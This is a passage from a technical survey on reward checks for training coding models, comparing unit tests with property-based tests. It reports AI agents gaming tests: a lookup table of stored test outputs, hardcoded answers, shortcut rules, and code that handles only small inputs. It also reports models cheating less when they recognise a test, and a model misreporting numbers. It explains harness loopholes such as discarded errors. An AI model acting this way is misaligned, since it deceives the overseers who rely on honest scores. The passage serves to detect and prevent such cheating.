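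| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited for false rejections | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with tests added against false acceptances | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The audited tasks led to scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than the original ones, although the two sets were the same size and about equally difficult. Replacing the never-solved tasks gave no such gain. Individual runs varied by a point or more, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

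Adding tests to catch false acceptances brought no detectable improvement. The added tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false acceptances in a sample of passing patches. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so the scores couldn't show whether the model had started writing fewer of them.

In the earlier experiments with randomly flipped rewards, false acceptances were slightly more harmful than false rejections. SWE-Gym may differ because its false rejections were so common and favoured programs that happened to match an unstated detail.

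Models can still learn a lot from imperfect tests. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 3,606 tasks with their original issues and tests, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 62.0%. According to Zhang and colleagues, strengthening loose tests on 4,889 tasks later in the same project brought a further gain, though only in single runs.

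### Cost, coverage and tasks with several right answers

The main practical differences are in what someone has to supply and where each kind of check tends to fail:

| | Unit tests | Property tests |
|---|---|---|
| What someone must supply | an expected answer for each input | properties and an input generator |
| Usual number of inputs | about 3 per task in MBPP, 105 in MBPP+ | 100 by default in Hypothesis |
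| Typical false acceptance | a bug on an untested input | the same, or behaviour that no property rules out |
| Typical false rejection | a wrong answer or an unstated detail | a false property or an invalid input |
| Several right answers | rejects those that nobody listed | can accept all of them |

Running a program on a hundred inputs and checking the outputs takes about the same compute whether the check uses known answers or a simple property. Some properties take more, such as P3, which needs two runs per check. For unit tests, Ye and colleagues reduced the compute by choosing a small set of inputs that exposed known errors, and the same approach should work for properties.

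Getting the checks right can take much more work than running them. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Repairs written by a model still need checking, because 61.9% of the repair tests that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote rejected the reference fix. Properties can also reject correct code, so they need screening too.

Properties seem most useful when a task has many right answers. In the pandas task, a property could require the right type of warning whenever someone uses the old feature, without specifying the warning's wording. All eight programs in the group would presumably have passed that part of the check. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets a similar standard for its training tasks, whose checks should cover every stated requirement without assuming a particular implementation.

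The person or model writing a property can add an unstated requirement just as easily as one writing a unit test, as happened with LeetProof's tie-breaking rule. A loose property also misses some errors. If the pandas check accepts any wording, it will accept a warning that tells users to do the wrong thing.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have trained the same model once on unit tests and once on property tests, with everything else held fixed. Kadam's study trained on property tests but had no unit-test version. Researchers have compared test execution with other signals, including the static analyser that Ouyang and colleagues used. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports that a learned reward model, which scores code without running it, did better in training than execution-based rewards. These results don't show how property tests would compare.

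The code rewards that laboratories describe are mostly unit tests. DeepSeek used them for DeepSeek-R1, and the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes the same approach for tasks built from GitHub changes. The Qwen Team thinks unit tests need few resources and are fairly robust, but capture only a small part of what a user wants. It therefore uses a language model to remove tasks whose instructions are unclear or don't match the tests. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks, while results on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same.

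*Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a production coding model whose reward is a pass or fail from pytest. Pytest can also run Hypothesis tests, so the reward could include property checks, but the description doesn't mention them. The clearest company statement about property-based testing is Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?*, which explains that Kiro's coding tool turns a user's requirements into properties and tests the generated code against them. The company doesn't describe using the results to train a model.

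Adding runs to Zhang's experiment that check the same hundred or so inputs against properties instead of known answers could fill the gap. On MBPP, where most tasks have one right answer, properties would probably do no better than the larger set of tests, and the useful result would be how much worse they do. Properties would have a better chance on tasks like those in SWE-Gym, because checking against known answers there rejects many correct programs.

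## How programs pass the checks without solving the task, and how to prevent it

A program can pass the unit test for `dedupe` by storing the list [1, 1, 2] with its answer, [1, 2], and returning nonsense for every other list. Property-based tests make such memorisation much harder because they run on freshly generated inputs. Even a generator that uses only the values 0 to 5 and stops at ten elements can produce more than 72 million lists, far too many for a table of stored answers.

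In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case of memorisation. They gave coding agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, then scored the finished programs on held-out tests. When the task was to write a C compiler, one agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

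If a training run saves one set of inputs and an agent can read the file, the agent can memorise a table of correct outputs for them. Changing the random seed between steps prevents this, because the table is useless on fresh inputs.

Properties and contracts have weaknesses of their own, and the remedy depends on which part of the check is at fault.

### Weak points in the check

A weak property accepts trivial programs, as P1 accepts program B's empty list. This problem is older than language models. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) describe in *EVILGENIE* how GenProg, a system that evolved programs by trial and error, was given the task of sorting a list. The check required only that the output be in order, and GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list. A property that relates the output to the input, as P2 does for `dedupe`, prevents this. Formal proof does not make up for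 a weak property, since Tan's model could prove that a program that always returned 0 met its specification.

When the task is to compress text, an encoder and decoder that both return their input unchanged satisfy a round-trip property without compressing anything. Decoding the encoder's output with a trusted decoder would catch this, but a new format doesn't have one yet. The check then needs another property, for example that a thousand copies of the same letter must shrink to under a hundred characters. It can't require every text to shrink, because no lossless compressor can do that. The encoder and decoder should also run in separate processes. Otherwise the encoder could keep the text in memory and return a short number that the decoder uses to look it up.

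The harness, the code that runs the program and applies the properties, can also be at fault. Suppose it discards any input on which the program raises an error, on the theory that the input must have been invalid. This version of `dedupe` then passes all three properties:

```python
def dedupe(xs):
    if len(xs) > 1:
        raise ValueError("unsupported input")
    return xs
```

If the harness discards inputs that cause errors, a program that should remove repeats from a list can pass by returning lists of at most one element unchanged and raising an error on all others. Those short lists have no repeats, so every output that gets checked is correct. To prevent this, the harness should test the precondition before it runs the program and count any later error as a failure. If the task calls for an error on certain inputs, a separate property can require it. The harness should also report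 how many inputs were checked against the properties, because passing on only five short lists is weak evidence that the program is correct.

Discarding timeouts creates the same loophole. Li, Su and colleagues had good reason to exclude failures caused by slow machines, but a program that loops forever on hard inputs also times out. One way to tell the two apart is to run a known-correct program on the same input and machine. If it finishes and the rollout doesn't, the rollout probably caused the timeout.

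The input generator can leave gaps too. The Hypothesis test for `dedupe` draws values from 0 to 5, and this program is correct for exactly those values:

```python
def dedupe(xs):
    return sorted(set(range(6)) & set(xs), key=xs.index)
```

The program returns an empty list for [7], an input the generator never produces. A model is unlikely to write this program without seeing the test. It is much more likely to write one that works only on small inputs. Gabor and colleagues found that, for one counting problem, Claude Code wrote a program that tried every arrangement when n was at most 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, with a comment that most large test cases probably had the answer 0.

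The remedy is to mix in inputs of other sizes and ranges. If one input in ten is much longer than the rest, a test of 100 inputs will almost certainly include several long ones. Checking P1, P2 and P3 is fast even on a list of 10,000 elements, whereas a slow reference program may never finish on inputs that large.

Programs can also tamper with the test process, whether the checks are properties or unit tests, so the harness should run where the program can't modify it.

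### Renaming the inputs

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses a metamorphic relation to catch a shortcut that a plain check accepts. In its logic puzzles, the answer is a short logic program. Each puzzle lists some trains, their cars and their directions, and the model must find a rule that explains the directions. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model could also answer "train0 goes east", which is right about both trains but isn't a rule.

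The plain check tests only whether the answer gives the right direction for each listed train, so it accepts both answers. Helff and colleagues then renamed every train and car, turning train0 into t1, for example, and tested each answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but the other answer fails because it refers to train0, which no longer exists. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the plain check but fails after renaming.

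They gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four levels of difficulty. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Hardest 250: solved after renaming | Hardest 250: shortcuts | All 1,000: shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

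On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% under the plain check instead of 3%. More reasoning also led to more shortcuts. GPT-5 mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high.

Some shortcuts were hard to recognise. In one, GPT-5 wrote an apparently general rule that a train goes east if it has any car on a list, but the list named one car from each eastbound train. Renaming exposes this shortcut as easily as the more obvious version.

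Helff and colleagues link the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, because the models trained without it took none. However, two models trained with it, Olmo-3 7B and Olmo-3 32B, also took none, and Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Olmo-3.1 32B is better evidence for the link, because it had the same kind of training as Olmo-3 32B but for longer, and it took some shortcuts.

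A training experiment gives more direct evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the plain check and the other by the check with renaming. In the run rewarded by the plain check, the scores from the two checks matched until around step 250. The plain score then kept rising while the score with renaming levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The gap stayed near zero in the run rewarded by the check with renaming.

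This is the best evidence so far that a metamorphic relation can keep a model from learning a shortcut, but it comes from one run of each kind, on puzzles rather than ordinary code. The second run also used the relation both as the reward and to measure shortcuts, so it would not have detected a shortcut that survives renaming.

`dedupe` has a similar relation. Negating every number in the input should negate every number in the output without changing their order. Program C fails this test because it returns [1, 2] for [1, 2] but [−2, −1] for [−1, −2]. The program that handles only the values 0 to 5 also fails. B and D pass because their mistakes don't depend on which numbers are in the list.

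### Held-out tests and model judges

In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues used held-out tests to measure how far visible tests overstate a program's quality. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Most visible tests cover one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features. A reference program passes both sets. For a database, the visible tests might group rows in one query and join two tables in another, while a held-out test does both at once.

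Nearly every agent did well on the visible tests, but the held-out scores varied widely. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a join. The gap between visible and held-out scores tended to be larger for larger programs. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with a reference program under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those over 25,000. But program size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

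Zhao and colleagues call the difference a reward hacking gap, but they also found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Features that worked alone and failed together were much more common, and these look more like ordinary bad programming. For a reward, the distinction hardly matters, because GRPO reinforces a false acceptance whether or not anything about it was deliberate. (The models in SpecBench were not being trained. They revised their programs against the visible tests.)

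One remedy is to make the visible tests more like the held-out ones. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. They suggest that better tests help when a model could do the work but had no incentive to, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it. A property-based test could cover many more combinations by generating queries and comparing the results with an existing database, but it would probably have the same problem when the task is too hard for the model.

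Held-out tests help less when they resemble the visible ones. In EVILGENIE, Gabor and colleagues gave three coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and randomly held out up to 30% of each problem's tests. They compared the held-out test results with the judgments of language models that read each final program, and a person reviewed every submission that any method flagged.

Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests and failed at least one held-out test. Seven were cheats, such as programs with stored answers, and three relied on a rule of thumb that didn't solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three programs from Claude Code that relied on a rule of thumb passed both sets of tests, because neither set included the inputs on which it fails. Property checks have the same limitation if the held-out inputs come from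 the same generator as the visible ones.

The model judges did better. On the 145 problems with clear statements and valid tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known cheats. Including the other nine problems, it missed 2 of 12 known cheats. There were few cheats overall, and nobody reviewed most submissions that no method flagged, so the true number of misses could be higher. Judges are also less accurate on longer and more varied work. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduced a set of 517 agent runs covering 54 kinds of cheating. According to Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the cheating.

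The other nine problems show how a bad check can encourage cheating. Most had several right answers, but the tests accepted only one, and some had tests that contradicted the problem statement. Codex, running GPT-5, hardcoded answers in four of the nine, compared with 0.7% of the ordinary problems. In one of them, the program receives a number N and must find positive integers A and M such that N is the smallest positive n for which Aⁿ − 1 is a multiple of M. For N = 1, any A works with M = 1, but the test accepted only A = 20,250,126.

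A property check would remove the problem. It can confirm that A and M are in the allowed range, that M divides A^N − 1, and that M does not divide A^(N/p) − 1 for any prime p that divides N. This accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, so a program that solves the task can pass, and there is no reason to store the expected answer.

### How often current models cheat

News outlets reported in December 2026 that the newest models cheat far less, based on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the safety company Gray Swan. Gray Swan measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary agent tasks, not all of them programming. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The seven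 lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models, and the highest, 62.8%, to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These rates may depend on whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). It cheated in 34% of runs in a separate environment built to tempt models into cheating, according to peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). Adding one line that said the environment was part of a benchmark lowered the rate to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The post calls its results very tentative.

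A model that rarely cheats on purpose still makes mistakes, and a weak check will reward those mistakes too. Learning to cheat in training can also make a model behave worse on other tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that a model that learned to exploit coding tasks became more misaligned on all of their other tests.

### Before training

The cheapest precaution is to run a few trivial programs against every property:

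| Trivial program for `dedupe` | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Returns its input unchanged | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Always returns [0] | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Always raises an error | rejects | rejects | rejects |

Each property accepts at least one of these programs, which is fine if the full set rejects them all. The last program tests the harness rather than the properties, and if it passes, the harness is discarding errors. This step misses less crude programs. For example, P1 and P2 together reject all four programs but still accept program C.

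A more thorough test is to fuzz the check by generating many wrong answers and seeing which ones it accepts. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) runs each answer through two checks, the one intended for training and a stricter one. Any answer that only the first accepts may reveal a bug. The next step is to fix any bug and repeat the process with new kinds of wrong answer.

Ray tried this on small Python tasks, such as reversing a string, using a deliberately faulty check. The check accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs, partly because it treated printed text as an answer. Requiring the function to return the right value reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to 0. Ray did not train a language model, but a simple search guided only by reward still exploited the faulty checks. On arithmetic problems, the search's final answers earned an average reward of 0.97, although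 only 15% were correct.

A fuzzing run should also include correct answers, or a check that rejects everything will look perfect. An existing JSON validator accepted none of the 80 faulty tool calls Ray fed it, but only because it couldn't parse any of the text. In a separate test on mathematics answers, a stricter checker rejected all 10 wrong answers that a more lenient one had accepted, and still accepted all 40 correct answers. But it could parse only 76 of the 100 answers, while the lenient one parsed 90, so it might reject correct answers in formats that the test didn't include.

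For `dedupe`, the stricter check could compare the output with that of a slow reference program. Fuzzing misses mistakes that nobody thought to generate and errors that both checks share.

Developers should freeze the contracts before training starts, as Tan did, along with any helper functions, so that the model can't change them. A frozen contract can still be weak, and if someone finds a fault during the run, it is better to correct the contract, record the change and rescore some earlier programs, because rewards from before and after the change aren't comparable. Freezing is harder when another model writes new checks during training, and the two models may settle on checks that incorrect programs can pass.

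### During training

Some properties should stay out of the reward to serve as an independent measure. They should differ in kind from the ones in the reward, not just run on new inputs. Holding back P3 would be a mistake, because the reward would then accept sorting. The negation relation is a better choice. It adds nothing to P1, P2 and P3 if they run on good inputs, but it can reveal that the generator uses too narrow a range of values. Held-out properties still miss any error that satisfies both them and the reward. They also stop being independent if developers repeatedly use them to choose between versions of the model.

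The next step is to track how often programs earn the reward but fail a hidden property. Let R = 1 if a rollout passes the reward check and H = 1 if it passes the hidden properties. The gap is

$$g=\Pr[R=1,\;H=0].$$

If the hidden properties are true, every program counted in g is wrong, so the share of rollouts that are false acceptances is at least g. If g rises during training, the model may be learning to exploit the check, although g did not rise in Zhang's runs on MBPP.

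*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) detects cheating with a second check that never affects the reward. Models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and the reward came from a test they could cheat. The second check was exact and recorded whether they had really reached the target. Of eight models, two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the models that hadn't learned to cheat on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the same test. About 1.2% were cheats. After subsequent reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%, and their reward rose while real success fell sharply. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated. Anyone who builds training data by keeping programs that pass a check should therefore also run the hidden properties on that data.

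Averaging the gap g over many tasks can hide a problem on one of them. If a run has 250 tasks and every rollout on one task is a false acceptance, g rises by at most 0.4 percentage points, so it helps to track each task separately. Errors that the hidden properties also accept do not raise g.

Finally, someone has to read samples of the programs that earned the reward. The most useful samples include programs that failed a hidden property, programs from tasks where the reward suddenly jumped, and some chosen at random. Random sampling alone easily misses rare cases. If 1% of rewarded programs pass the checks without solving the task, a random sample of 100 will contain none of them 37% of the time. A model judge can screen far more programs than a person can and flag the suspicious ones for a person to read.

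Readers also make mistakes. peralice skimmed Fable 5.2 runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating and at first blamed the grader, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. Because people and model judges can both be unreliable, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. The same idea could work in a training run if a few tasks that never affect the reward contained a known loophole. This would show whether the model uses planted loopholes, but not whether it has found others.
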